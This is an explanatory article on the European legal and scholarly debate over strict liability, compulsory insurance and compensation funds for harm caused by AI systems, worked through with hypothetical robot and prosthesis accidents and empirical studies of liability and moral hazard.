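# Compensation Funds, Strict Liability and Compulsory Insurance for Harm Caused by AI: The Scholarly Debate

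## What are the three ways to pay for harm caused by AI?

Civil liability for AI is the part of private law that decides who pays when an AI system injures a person or damages property. Safety regulation tries to prevent accidents, while liability law determines afterwards whether the loss stays with the victim or moves to someone else.

Three ways to pay for harm caused by AI dominate the debate. Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm that its activity or product caused, whether or not it was careless. Compulsory insurance is a legal duty to hold insurance that pays victims when the policyholder is liable. A compensation fund is a pool of money, raised by levy or tax, that pays victims without a finding of fault. The three can work together, as they do for cars in many countries. Scholars disagree on whether a fund for AI should replace liability and insurance, serve as a backup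 to them, or not exist.

A hypothetical accident helps show how the three approaches differ. A delivery company runs small wheeled robots on city pavements. It bought them from a manufacturer that still updates their software. A robot swerves into a pedestrian and breaks her hip. Her medical bills and lost earnings come to €300,000, and nobody can readily say why the robot swerved.

### Strict liability, and the fault rule it departs from

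In most European countries the pedestrian's ordinary claim would rest on fault-based liability, under which the defendant pays only if the victim shows, or the law presumes, that it was careless. Wendehorst explains in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter written in 2021, that the loss has already fallen on the victim, so the law needs a reason to shift it, and the defendant's fault supplies one. The pedestrian must prove her injury, a careless act or omission by one of the companies, and a causal link between the two. The injury is easy to prove, but to prove the rest she needs to know what went on inside the robot. The European Commission argued in its *AI Liability Directive* (2022), a proposal that never became law, that the complexity, autonomy and opacity of AI can make such proof difficult or prohibitively expensive. If she fails, she bears the €300,000 loss herself.

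Under strict liability, the victim has to prove only the damage and a causal link to the robot's harmful functioning, not carelessness, according to the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). The justification for shifting the loss also changes from blame to control. In its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), the Parliament compared the operator of an AI system to the owner of a car. The operator is the person or company that controls the running of the system and benefits from it. So once the pedestrian shows that the robot hit her, the delivery company pays €300,000, even if it maintained the machine perfectly.

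The delivery company may not bear the cost in the end. Whoever paid the victim has a right, called recourse, to recover the money from the party that caused the harm. If faulty software caused the swerve, the delivery company can pursue the manufacturer. Whichever company ends up with the cost will try to pass some of it on to customers. Much of the attraction for the pedestrian is that she takes no part in this second dispute. She is paid before the companies, which hold the logs and employ the engineers, argue about the cause.

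Strict liability for operators, as in the example, requires no defect, but strict liability for products, which is the kind in current EU law, usually does. The victim of a defective product need not prove carelessness but must still prove that the product was unsafe.

### Compulsory insurance

If the delivery company owns €50,000 and has no insurance, the pedestrian can collect at most €50,000, even if the damages are higher. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it is too poor to pay the damages it would owe. The threat of damages therefore does not fully deter such a company.

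Compulsory insurance fills that gap by making sure there is money to pay whatever the liability rule awards. The insurer pays first, minus any excess that the policy leaves to the company. Insurance does not replace the liability rule, because the insurer owes only what the company owes. The pedestrian must therefore prove the same things as she would without it. Under a fault rule, the insurer pays her nothing if she cannot show that the company was careless.

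The cost then spreads over everyone who buys insurance. Suppose one robot in a thousand causes an accident like this each year. The expected annual loss per robot is 0.001 × €300,000, or €300, and the annual premium will be somewhat higher to cover the insurer's expenses and profit. An insurer that can tell safe operators from dangerous ones will charge the dangerous ones more. Insurers can also take over the victim's claims against third parties, such as the manufacturer, and may recover part of the payout.

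### Replacement funds and residual funds

With a compensation fund, the pedestrian applies to an administrator. She must show that she was injured and that an AI system of the kind the fund covers caused the injury, but she does not have to prove carelessness or a defect. The fund pays first, and the cost falls on taxpayers or on the companies that pay the levy, the charge that finances the fund. The levy can be flat, meaning the rate is the same however safe a company is, or risk-rated, meaning the rate varies with safety. If a flat levy falls on 10,000 robots, this accident costs €30 per robot, and the delivery company pays the same rate as everyone else unless the fund can recover the money from it. Much of the worry that funds weaken incentives to take care comes from this equal sharing of costs.

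A replacement fund replaces the victim's right to sue. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, contrasts the "stick" of ordinary liability with a "net" of no-fault schemes that remove liability and aim for quick relief. A residual fund keeps the right to sue and pays only when liability and insurance have not paid the victim.

The table shows what the pedestrian receives in five versions of the accident. It assumes that she can prove carelessness in every version except the second, and that both funds pay losses in full, though a real scheme might not.

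| Version of the accident | Fault-based liability alone | Strict liability alone | Strict liability and compulsory insurance | The same, plus a residual fund | Replacement fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator can pay | €300,000 | €300,000 | €300,000 | €300,000 | €300,000 |
| Operator can pay, but she cannot prove carelessness | €0 | €300,000 | €300,000 | €300,000 | €300,000 |
| Operator owns €50,000 and buys insurance only if the law demands it | €50,000 | €50,000 | €300,000 | €300,000 | €300,000 |
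| Operator owns €50,000 and has no insurance, even where the law demands it | €50,000 | €50,000 | €50,000 | €300,000 | €300,000 |
| Nobody can identify the robot | €0 | €0 | €0 | €300,000 | €300,000 |

On these assumptions, the pedestrian fares equally well under either kind of fund, but the two differ in who pays. With a residual fund, the operator or its insurer still covers the whole loss in the first three versions, and the fund pays only in the last two. With a replacement fund, the levy-payers cover the loss in all five.

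### How the dispute arose in Europe

On 16 February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose a law on robots, because Parliament cannot introduce EU legislation itself. The Commission could refuse but would have to give reasons (Insurance Journal, 2017).

Later summaries make this resolution sound firmer than it was. Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, describes a plan for strict or risk-based liability of operators or owners, with mandatory insurance and a central fund. But the Parliament left the liability rule open. It asked the Commission to evaluate whether to choose strict liability or a "risk management approach", which would place liability on whoever can minimise the risk. It called obligatory insurance "a possible solution" and said a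 fund "could" supplement it where no cover existed, which describes a residual fund on the model of motor insurance. The language is firmer only in the annex, where an insurance scheme and a supplementary fund "should" exist.

The Parliament asked the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" several options, including limited liability for a manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who contributes to a fund or jointly takes out insurance. The other options include a fund that would do more than cover uninsured damage, a choice between a one-off fee and periodic contributions, and the notorious suggestion of legal personality for robots. In another paragraph, however, the Parliament opposed restricting the type or extent of damages, except for property damage, "on the sole grounds" that a non-human agent had done the harm. It therefore probably did not intend to cap the pedestrian's claim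 for a broken hip.

On the day of the vote, Nicolas Jeanmart of the insurers' trade body Insurance Europe criticised the call to consider a blanket compulsory insurance scheme for robot producers, according to EUbusiness' *Concerns raised over European Parliament robotics report* (2017).

By 2020 the Parliament had a full draft regulation, which Wendehorst judged "much more mature" than the 2017 text. Members backed it on 20 October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The draft mainly sought to make operators of high-risk AI strictly liable. High-risk systems, which an annex would list, were those that act autonomously and have a significant potential to cause harm at random, beyond what people can reasonably expect. Their operators could not avoid liability by showing they had been diligent or that the AI had acted on its own, but force majeure remained a defence, and the victim's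 own fault could reduce or remove the claim. They also had to hold insurance up to the limits of the regime. For all other AI, the draft kept fault-based liability but presumed the operator was at fault. The operator then had to prove its diligence by showing that it chose a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed the updates.

The European Parliament's draft paired the strict rule with a liability cap, a maximum on what the liable party must pay for one event. The cap was €2 million for death or injury, and €1 million for property damage and for significant immaterial harm that led to a verifiable economic loss. If delivery robots had been on the list, the pedestrian would have received her full €300,000. But all the victims of one operation had to share the maximum. If the robot had caused a crash that injured ten people, each with a loss of €300,000,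 their claims would have totalled €3 million, and the €2 million cap would have limited each of them to €200,000.

An operator could seek reimbursement from other operators, in proportion to their control over the risk, or from the producer of a defective system, but only after the victim had received all the compensation due under the regulation.

The Parliament had become more cautious about funds and gave them a narrower role than in 2017. It rejected an EU-level mechanism "funded with public money" as a way to fill gaps in insurance. This did not contradict the 2017 text, which had referred to contributions from industry. The Parliament still encouraged member states to set up special funds for exceptional cases, such as mass damage far above the caps, or harm from a system not yet classified as high-risk and therefore uninsured.

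The Commission proposed a lighter instrument on 28 September 2022, which kept fault-based liability but made it easier for victims to prove their claims. A court could order a defendant to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, and could presume a breach of duty if the defendant refused. If the victim had established fault, and the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI's output, the court could presume that it had. The pedestrian would still have had to show that the delivery company had neglected some duty, such as monitoring the robot, and that the robot's behaviour had injured her. The presumption would have supplied the causal link between the neglect and the robot's swerve, though the company could have rebutted it.

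The European Commission called rebuttable presumptions the "least interventionist tool". Among the 233 responses to its public consultation, citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported strict liability with mandatory insurance, while most businesses thought strict liability disproportionate. The Commission left strict liability and mandatory insurance to a later review, partly because the products that might justify them were not yet widely on the market. None of the three policy options it compared included a compensation fund.

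That review never came. The Commission announced in its work programme of 11 February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, citing "No foreseeable agreement", as quoted in IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. In May, the European Parliament's internal market committee called adoption premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's official history of the file, *AI liability directive*. The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025 and published the notice on 6 October, according to its *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025). Bertolini's study came out on 24 July, eight days after the approval, and argued for strict liability on a single operator, who would pay the victim and then seek to recover the money from others in the supply chain. Bertolini expected withdrawal to leave a patchwork of national rules, but thought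 that passing the 2022 proposal unchanged would be worse.

### The law in December 2026

Neither the 2020 draft nor the 2022 proposal became law, but the EU did revise its Product Liability Directive, the 1985 regime of strict liability for defective products. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", a date older commentary often repeats, which left products first sold on 9 December under neither directive. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the error on 7 May 2026. The 1985 rules continue to govern products that reached the market earlier, so for years two robots in use at the same time may fall under different law.

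The new directive treats software as a product, whether it is built into a machine or supplied separately. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property unless it is used only for professional purposes, and the loss of non-professional data. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

Suppose the delivery robot is new enough for these rules. The pedestrian claims against the manufacturer, or against the importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU. She must prove a defect, her damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or the law requires, and the court must take into account any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. If her claim is plausible, the manufacturer must disclose relevant evidence, and if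 it refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect if she shows an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, and swerving into a person on an open pavement may well count as one. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control, though member states may remove this defence in some cases. It generally cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after sale if the cause was a software update within its control or the lack of an update needed for safety.

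Bertolini objects that the test of defectiveness and the defence of undiscoverable defects in effect reintroduce fault, and notes that few victims brought cases under the 1985 directive, let alone won them. The first point is persuasive for a learning system whose designers did everything anyone then knew how to do. The second is weaker because claims that insurers settle never appear in the court records, and the 1985 rules lacked the new presumptions.

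The directive gives the pedestrian no claim against the delivery company just for operating the robot. The company counts as a manufacturer only in special cases, such as when it put its own brand on the robot. Otherwise she depends on national law, which often means proving fault. The directive also does not require insurance. It does not allow contracts or national law to limit what a liable company owes the victim, so it has no equivalent of the 2020 caps. If the manufacturer is insolvent, a member state may pay her from a compensation scheme, but it does not have to create one.

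## Would a compensation fund make AI companies less careful?

A company that must pay for the injuries it causes has a financial reason to prevent them when prevention costs less than paying. Economists say that liability "internalises" the cost of accidents, because harm to other people becomes an expense of the business. If a fund or an insurer pays instead, the company may take less care, a tendency economists call moral hazard. The size of this effect depends on how the fund or insurer charges the company, and on whether liability was making the company careful to begin with.

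### A precaution that costs €3 million

Suppose the manufacturer of the delivery robots could spend €3 million a year on better testing, which would reduce the harm its robots cause from an average of €10 million a year to €4 million. Under strict liability the manufacturer pays for all of this harm, so it buys the testing, which saves it €6 million a year in compensation.

Fault-based liability can lead to the same decision. If courts consider it careless to omit a precaution that saves twice its cost, a manufacturer that skips the testing owes €10 million, and one that pays for it owes nothing. In theory, this incentive is larger than under strict liability, which fits Bertolini's view that fault rules deter better. But it works only if victims can discover and prove that the manufacturer skipped the testing, and AI makes both difficult.

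Now suppose a replacement fund pays the victims, and ten equal companies finance it through a flat levy. The testing would still prevent €6 million of harm, but the ten companies would share the saving equally. The manufacturer would not spend €3 million on the testing, because its own levy would fall by only €0.6 million.

The other nine companies face the same costs and savings. If none of them buys the testing, the fund pays out €100 million a year and each company's levy is €10 million. If all ten bought it, each would pay €7 million, made up of €3 million for testing and €4 million in levy. Every company would be better off and victims would suffer €60 million less harm, yet no company gains by being the first to buy the testing. The problem arises with as few as three companies, since each would then keep only €2 million of the €6 million its testing saves, which is less than the €3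 million the testing costs.

A risk-rated levy can avoid this. If half of the levy depends on the manufacturer's expected harm and half is flat, testing saves the manufacturer €3.3 million (half of €6 million plus half of €0.6 million), so it buys the testing. The levy does not have to be perfectly risk-rated, since in this example it is enough if about 45% of it depends on the manufacturer's own expected harm.

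Recourse has the same effect after the accident. If the fund recovers half of its payouts from the companies whose robots caused the injuries, and the levy covers the rest, the manufacturer again saves €3.3 million.

Both remedies need information. To set a risk-rated levy, the fund must know how many robots each company runs and how dangerous they are. If accidents are frequent, the fund can judge the danger from past claims. At €300,000 per injury, €10 million of harm a year means about 33 injuries and €4 million means about 13, so one year of claims would show the difference. But €10 million is also the expected annual harm from a 1% annual chance of a €1 billion accident. If testing cuts that chance to 0.4%, the expected harm again falls to €4 million, but past claims will reveal almost nothing about the difference, because over ten years the untested company has a 90% chance of having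 no accident and the tested one has a 96% chance. For rare accidents, the fund would have to inspect the companies' testing.

Recourse does not require a forecast, but the fund must know whose system caused the injury, so it has no company to pursue when nobody can identify the robot. If the right of recourse depends on fault, the fund must also prove that the company was careless. This is the same problem of proof the victim would have faced, though the fund has more expertise and money.

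### Insurance has the same weakness

Strict liability has its full effect on care only if the company bears the loss. If the manufacturer is fully insured at a fixed premium, the testing saves it nothing, even less than under the flat levy.

Insurers can reduce the problem with an excess (deductible), or with lower premiums for companies that take precautions or have few claims. The table shows both applied to the same €3 million precaution.

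| Who pays the victims, and how they charge the company | Saving to the company from the precaution | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|
| The company itself, under strict liability | €6 million | Yes |
| Fund with a flat levy on ten companies | €0.6 million | No |
| Fund with a levy that is half flat and half risk-rated | €3.3 million | Yes |
| Insurer, full cover at a fixed premium | €0 | No |
| Insurer, fixed premium, with a deductible of half of each loss | €3 million | It breaks even |
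| Insurer, full cover at a premium that follows expected harm | €6 million | Yes |

A deductible large enough to change a company's behaviour may be too large for a small company to pay, so premiums matter more. *In support of "no-fault" civil liability rules for artificial intelligence* (Marchisio, 2021) points out that insurers pass the cost of payouts back to companies through higher premiums, so insured companies still feel some of the pressure of liability.

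An insurer and a fund that charge in the same way give companies the same incentive to be careful, but an insurer is more likely to charge according to risk. If it charges every company the average price, it will lose its safest customers to a competitor that inspects them and charges them less. A public fund has no competitor, so its levy will reflect each company's risk only if the law or the fund's managers require it. However, a single fund would have data on every claim in the industry, while each insurer has data only on its own customers' claims, and this is an advantage when a technology is new and has little accident history.

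Lior (2022), a legal scholar, proposes to control moral hazard by requiring businesses to meet certain safety standards to keep their insurance valid. The paper proposes extending existing compulsory no-fault schemes, in which the insurer pays without anyone having to prove carelessness, to activities that AI takes over. Lior prefers this to a new policy or fund for AI because regulators and insurers lack the knowledge and time to design one. The paper cites the UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which extended ordinary motor insurance to self-driving cars. Lior takes no position on the best liability rule overall, but considers strict liability the surest way to make businesses buy insurance.

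A condition of this kind can be a strong incentive, because a manufacturer that omits the testing loses its cover and faces the whole €10 million itself. But the victim could then lose too, unless the insurer has to pay her first and recover the money from the manufacturer. The insurer must also know which precautions to demand. Lior avoids a new AI policy because insurers know too little about the risks, which is also a reason to doubt that they can write good safety conditions yet. They are probably best placed to write them where AI replaces a familiar activity such as driving, for which they already have records of what accidents cost.

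### Who can take the precaution?

Liability and levies improve safety only if they fall on someone who can prevent harm. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin, argued in *Robot Liability* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2018) that this is the manufacturer. A human driver decides how a conventional car behaves, but an autonomous car follows an algorithm that the manufacturer determines and that is identical across the fleet. The manufacturer is therefore what economists call the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent accidents at the lowest cost, and it may be the only party that can prevent them at all.

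Wagner therefore opposed strict liability for users, which the European Parliament had raised as an option in 2017. If the delivery company had to pay for every injury, the manufacturer would face a cost only when the delivery company recovered the money from it or demanded safer robots. Wagner thought that recourse claims would waste money on administration. He considered fault-based liability enough to stop users from misusing the robot or interfering with its software, provided that manufacturers sold hardware and software as a closed package. He made an exception for robots that users assemble from separate components or can modify, because a victim cannot be expected to work out which component failed.

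Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2021) wrote *EU liability rules in the age of Artificial Intelligence* for a think tank, with support from its members Google and Vodafone. They agree that control is moving towards producers, but argue that operators still decide where to use a system, whether to supervise it and whether to install updates. The delivery company, for example, could keep its robots off crowded pavements at rush hour. Wagner's fault rule would make the company liable for injuries from rush-hour deliveries only if a court found those deliveries careless, and many courts might not. Strict liability would make the company take the injuries into account whether or not the deliveries were careless.

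The case for manufacturer liability is therefore strongest for accidents that start in the software, and for closed systems that the operator cannot alter. Likewise, if a fund charges only delivery companies, even a levy that perfectly matches each company's risk will give the manufacturer no financial reason to test its robots, unless the fund charges less to companies that buy tested ones.

### Accidents that no precaution would prevent

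Marchisio objects that liability cannot deter some AI accidents because they are beyond anyone's control. An algorithm that keeps learning may behave in ways its programmers could not foresee, and cause harm even though nobody made a mistake in designing or building it. More spending on safety would not have prevented such an accident. Liability would only make AI products more expensive or keep them off the market, which would make the public less safe if those products are safer than the people they replace.

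Marchisio proposes a narrow no-fault scheme that would pay victims, and release producers and programmers from liability, only where there was no evidence of negligence and the system complied with scientifically validated standards. Ordinary liability would continue in all other cases. Marchisio limits the scheme because of moral hazard, citing New Zealand, where a broad no-fault scheme covers medical injuries and it is difficult to make sure that potential injurers take enough care.

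If the standards required the €3 million testing, the scheme would give manufacturers a strong reason to do it, because a manufacturer that skipped it would lose its protection and face the full €10 million. If the standards did not require the testing, a manufacturer that complied with them would save nothing by doing it. The scheme's effect therefore depends heavily on who writes the standards and how quickly they change, which Marchisio leaves open.

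The claim that liability cannot deter unforeseeable accidents also has a problem. The manufacturer may be unable to foresee a particular swerve, but it can often reduce the number of swerves across the fleet by testing for longer, limiting where the robots go or releasing them later. Strict liability gives it an incentive to do all three. Buiten and colleagues similarly suggest that courts might judge autonomous AI by its overall failure rate instead of by the individual error.

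Marchisio acknowledged in 2021 that existing liability rules had not so far discouraged innovation in AI. Investment was large, and financial firms had used AI under those rules for more than a decade. But Marchisio argued that self-driving cars and medical AI would expose companies to greater risks.

### Does liability make products safer in practice?

All of this assumes that companies respond to liability. Bertolini doubted in 2025 that they do to any measurable extent, and gave more weight to reputation and safety regulation. Lawsuits are slow and uncertain, whereas bad publicity hurts at once. Boeing's share price fell immediately after two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX, which investigators traced to a design defect. Bertolini also compares the United States, where people bring tens of thousands of product liability cases a year, with 25 EU countries that together had 798 between 2000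 and 2016. European products are surely not that much safer, so something other than litigation must determine safety.

The Boeing example is weaker than it looks. The company had a valuable reputation before the crashes, and that did not prevent the defect. Part of the fall in its share price may have been due to lawsuits investors expected. The transatlantic comparison is better evidence that the number of lawsuits matters little, but it doesn't show how safe European products would be without any liability.

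Much of Bertolini's case comes from *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), in which the economists Polinsky and Shavell reviewed studies of three products during a period when American litigation grew rapidly:

- **Small aircraft.** Manufacturers' liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. The rate of fatal accidents kept falling, but more slowly than before.
- **Cars.** A statistical analysis of deaths between 1950 and 1988 found essentially no effect. Five case studies found that liability had never been necessary for a safety improvement, though it had sometimes hastened one.
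- **The vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus.** Lawsuits rose from an average of two a year in 1978–80 to 217 a year in 1985–87. The vaccine stayed essentially the same.

Polinsky and Shavell concluded that liability adds little to safety where customers and regulators already put strong pressure on manufacturers to make safe products. They also noted that delivering a dollar to a victim costs more than a dollar in legal expenses, so a small gain in safety may not be worth the cost.

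Goldberg and Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that a handful of weak studies could not justify abolishing a whole area of law. They thought aircraft and vaccines were poor examples, because an aircraft maker has to prevent crashes to have a working product, and biology and regulation leave vaccine makers few alternative designs. They also argued that lawsuits alert journalists and regulators to dangers, so reputation and regulation would work less well without them. Polinsky and Shavell had accepted that this could happen. Goldberg and Zipursky also cited a 1983 study by Eads and Reuter, based on interviews with executives of large firms, which found that liability influenced design more than regulation or reputation did, although the executives often could not tell what the law required of them. Polinsky and Shavell had left out such studies because they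 measure what executives report rather than accidents.

The evidence gives more reason to doubt the size of the effect than to conclude that there is none. It is also about an increase in liability, whereas a replacement fund would remove liability altogether.

Polinsky and Shavell themselves stated the most important limit on applying their argument to AI. The argument is about customers, who can stop buying a dangerous product. They consider the case for liability stronger when a company injures strangers, who cannot respond by buying less. The pedestrian with the broken hip is a stranger to both the manufacturer and the delivery company, so their scepticism about liability applies less to her than to someone injured by their own household robot. It also applies less to any AI product that regulators supervise less closely than aircraft.

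### What happened when aircraft makers lost their liability

A 1994 American law allowed a cleaner test of moral hazard, though among aircraft owners and pilots rather than manufacturers. The General Aviation Revitalization Act freed makers of aircraft with fewer than 20 seats from product liability claims once an aircraft was 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Helland and Tabarrok used this age limit to study the effect of losing the right to sue. Tabarrok reported in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) that the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6%.

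In an earlier version of the paper, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) compared aircraft on either side of the age limit before and after the law, controlling for model, year of manufacture and the ordinary effects of age, and found a fall in accidents of about 11%. They found almost the same fall among aircraft that turned 18 after 1994, and none when they pretended that the law had passed in 1987. Owners of the exempted aircraft flew less at night, and pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. The fall seemed to come almost entirely from minor accidents, although Helland and Tabarrok put little weight on that result because such accidents are rare.

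Bertolini cites Helland and Tabarrok's 2012 paper for the claim that the number of accidents was "unaltered" and that manufacturers did not lower their standards. But Helland and Tabarrok found fewer accidents, and their method cannot show what manufacturers did, because the manufacturers had designed these aircraft at least 18 years earlier and could hardly change their safety when the exemption began. The study does show that people who control a risk take more care when they lose their compensation, even when their own lives are already at stake.

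For AI, this finding suggests that if a fund fully compensates owners of household robots or self-driving cars however they behave, some will probably supervise the machines less. Making manufacturers strictly liable to these owners carries the same risk, so the risk is no reason to prefer either system. The finding has little relevance to pedestrians, who have almost no control over the machines. It also doesn't show how an AI company would react to a flat levy.

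Liability can also reduce safety by keeping older, less safe products in use. In *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, Nelson and Drews (2008) estimate that rising liability costs cut sales of new small aircraft by 90%. They estimate that because pilots kept flying older aircraft, the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. This is the best evidence for Marchisio's fear, but it assumes that liability caused the collapse in sales, and the period also included a deep recession. The finding applies to AI only where the new system is safer than what it replaces. That may be true of a self-driving car that replaces a tired driver, but it is less obvious for a pavement robot that replaces a courier on foot.

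The closest comparison with a replacement fund is no-fault motor insurance, under which injured people claim from their own insurer and the law restricts their right to sue the driver who hit them. Elizabeth Landes in 1982, and David Cummins and colleagues in 2001, found more fatal accidents where American states had restricted lawsuits, but David Loughran of the research institute RAND found no clear effect in 2001. The disagreement is unsurprising because most drivers have insurance under either system and all of them have reason to fear a crash. An AI company can't be physically injured, and it can calculate the return on a precaution more coolly than a driver can. It may therefore respond more strongly than drivers do when a fund pays compensation on its behalf, and a flat levy would be a riskier choice for AI than the mixed results from the roads suggest.

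## Should a fund replace liability or only fill its gaps?

Much of the support for funds comes from people who doubt that victims can prove what an AI system did. Bertolini's 2025 study illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical car crash, loosely based on a real one. A man who has lost both arms drives an adapted car using a bionic prosthesis, in which an AI system turns signals from his nerves into movement. He leaves the road, hits an obstacle and dies. He may simply have made a mistake, or the prosthesis may have misread the signals or failed in some other way. The firm that maintains it may have done its work badly, or he may have missed a maintenance appointment. Even if the prosthesis did fail, a trained wearer might have been able to react in time.

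In a simpler case of uncertain causation, two hunters fire at the same moment, one bullet hits a third hunter, and nobody can tell who fired it. The usual solution is joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect the full sum from either of them. That seems fair because both fired. Bertolini argues that the crash is different because it is as if nobody knew whether the third hunter had been shot, attacked by a wolf or struck by a falling branch. Joint liability assumes that everyone who must pay is at least partly responsible, but the maker of the prosthesis and the maintenance firm may both have had nothing to do with the death.

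### What a fund does for proof

Suppose the man's family has lost €500,000. In court they must show that the prosthesis caused the crash, and usually also which company was responsible for the failure. A fund pays without naming a wrongdoer, so the family doesn't have to identify the company. But a fund for AI still has to establish that an AI system caused the harm, which here means distinguishing this crash from one in which the driver misjudged a bend. New Zealand's general accident scheme avoids this problem by covering injuries from almost any accident.

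The American vaccine programme shows how an eligibility rule can work. Congress created it in 1986, during a surge of lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine, and finances it with a tax of 75 cents on each dose for every disease the dose protects against. Its Vaccine Injury Table lists injuries and the period in which the first symptoms of each must appear. Under the 2017 version, if a person developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, between 3 and 42 days after a seasonal flu vaccine, the programme presumed that the vaccine had caused it unless the government proved another cause. Someone whose symptoms began on day 50 could still claim, but had to prove causation with medical evidence.

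The table moves much of the argument about causation from individual cases to the officials who write the table. In 1995 the government removed seizure disorders from the entry for the whooping cough vaccine, and families with such claims then had to prove causation case by case.

A table for bionic arms might presume that the arm caused a crash if its log showed that it failed to carry out a command in the ten seconds before. Logs alone are less useful to a victim who has to sue. Bertolini and Episcopo (2021), in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that even after a company hands over its data, the victim can still need an engineer to interpret them, which deters small claims. A fund could hire engineers once and use them for every claimant.

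Deciding what belongs in the table is harder. Vaccine researchers can compare millions of people who received nearly identical doses. Far fewer people wear bionic arms, and a software update can change how all the arms behave, so last year's accidents may be a poor guide to this year's.

Even good statistics leave a fund with a difficult choice, because they can show roughly how many deaths the arms caused but not which ones. Suppose 100 wearers die in unexplained crashes, each leaving a loss of €500,000, and a comparison with other drivers suggests that the arms caused 30 of the deaths. If no family can show more than a 30% chance that the arm was to blame, all 100 will probably lose in court, although the arms have caused €15 million of harm. A fund that paid every family in full would spend €50 million. If it instead paid each family €150,000, it would spend €15 million, and the makers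 would be charged for roughly the harm their arms cause. But the 30 families with a genuine claim would receive only 30% of their loss, and the other 70 would receive money for accidents the arms did not cause.

### From more funds to a single operator

The European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies gave funds a limited role in its November 2019 report. Under Finding 34, a fund may protect victims who are entitled to compensation under the liability rules but cannot get it. The model was motor insurance, where a fund pays for injuries caused by uninsured or unidentified cars. The driver's family could use this narrow kind of residual fund if the liable company were bankrupt, but not if they had failed to establish that anyone was liable, because they would then not be entitled to compensation.

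Bertolini was more open to funds in an earlier study for the European Parliament, published in July 2020. He proposed choosing one strictly liable party for each class of technology, such as drones or medical software, according to who could best identify, control and manage the risk. That party would pay the victim and then spread the cost through prices, contracts and recourse. He accepted compulsory insurance as one way to manage risk, but warned that a general duty to insure could discourage new technologies where data were too scarce to estimate the risk. In some of those cases he suggested automatic no-fault funds. Producers, service providers, users or taxpayers could finance them, and payments would typically have caps.

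A new fund has no more data than an insurer, but unlike an insurer, it can raise the levy on the whole industry after a bad year or ask the government for money. If taxpayers cover the shortfall, however, the companies that profit from the technology no longer bear its costs, an outcome Bertolini's approach was meant to prevent.

In 2021, Bertolini and Episcopo largely agreed with the Expert Group's suggestions on insurance and funds, but wanted to expand the role of funds significantly. They thought funds might be more efficient than insurance where a technology had too few users to share the risk, or where the risk was too large or too hard to calculate. They also wanted funds to handle small claims. If a household robot ruins a €400 rug and an expert report costs €2,000, the owner will not sue even with a strong case, and the manufacturer will not pay for the damage.

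Bertolini and Episcopo defended public money for funds where a fundamental right was at stake, such as the rights of people with disabilities. A bionic arm fits this argument well because it can restore a person's independence, few people need one, and making them pay for all its risks through the price might put it out of reach. The argument does not apply to a delivery company's robots, whose main benefit is cheaper deliveries. Bertolini and Episcopo presented funds more as an alternative to insurance than to lawsuits, though they allowed for liability caps, which would reduce what a victim could otherwise claim.

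The emphasis had changed again by 2025, when Bertolini's study set out a strict liability model that holds a single operator liable, relies on recourse and insurance, and gives funds no role. The operator would be the last company to deal with the victim while controlling the AI system to provide a product or service. Alternatively, the law could use the categories of the EU's AI Act. The provider, which puts the system on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it professionally, would then each be liable for their own activities. Liability would not be capped, because a €2 million limit may be far too high for a smart-home device and far too low for a driverless car crash with several victims.

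The study argues for recourse because one victim with a modest loss cannot afford a lawsuit about a design flaw, whereas an operator that has compensated fifty people for the same malfunction can combine the claims and sue the manufacturer, or use them to negotiate a lower price. Bertolini also prefers to hold one operator liable rather than several jointly liable, as in the Parliament's 2020 draft. If each operator might have to pay for everything, each would insure against the same accidents, including ones it could not have prevented.

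Making a single operator liable settles which company the family should claim from. The study goes too far in suggesting that no causal uncertainty remains, because its proposed rule still covers only harm that an AI system caused. In discussing the crash, the study itself accepts that the companies would owe nothing if the driver's mistake alone explained it. The victim would also go unpaid if the operator were bankrupt and uninsured, which is the case the Expert Group's fund would cover.

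The following table applies these schemes to the family's €500,000 loss. It assumes that no legal presumption helps them in court, and that the fund in the last column uses an injury table and pays in full.

| What the family can show | Separate claims against maker and maintenance firm | One strictly liable operator | Separate claims, plus the Expert Group's fund | Replacement fund with an injury table |
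|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arm failed, but not which company was responsible | €0 | €500,000 | €0 | €500,000 |
| The arm failed, and the liable company is bankrupt and uninsured | €0 | €0 | €500,000 | €500,000 |
| Only that the crash meets the conditions in the injury table | €0 | €0 | €0 | €500,000 |
| Nothing about the cause | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 |

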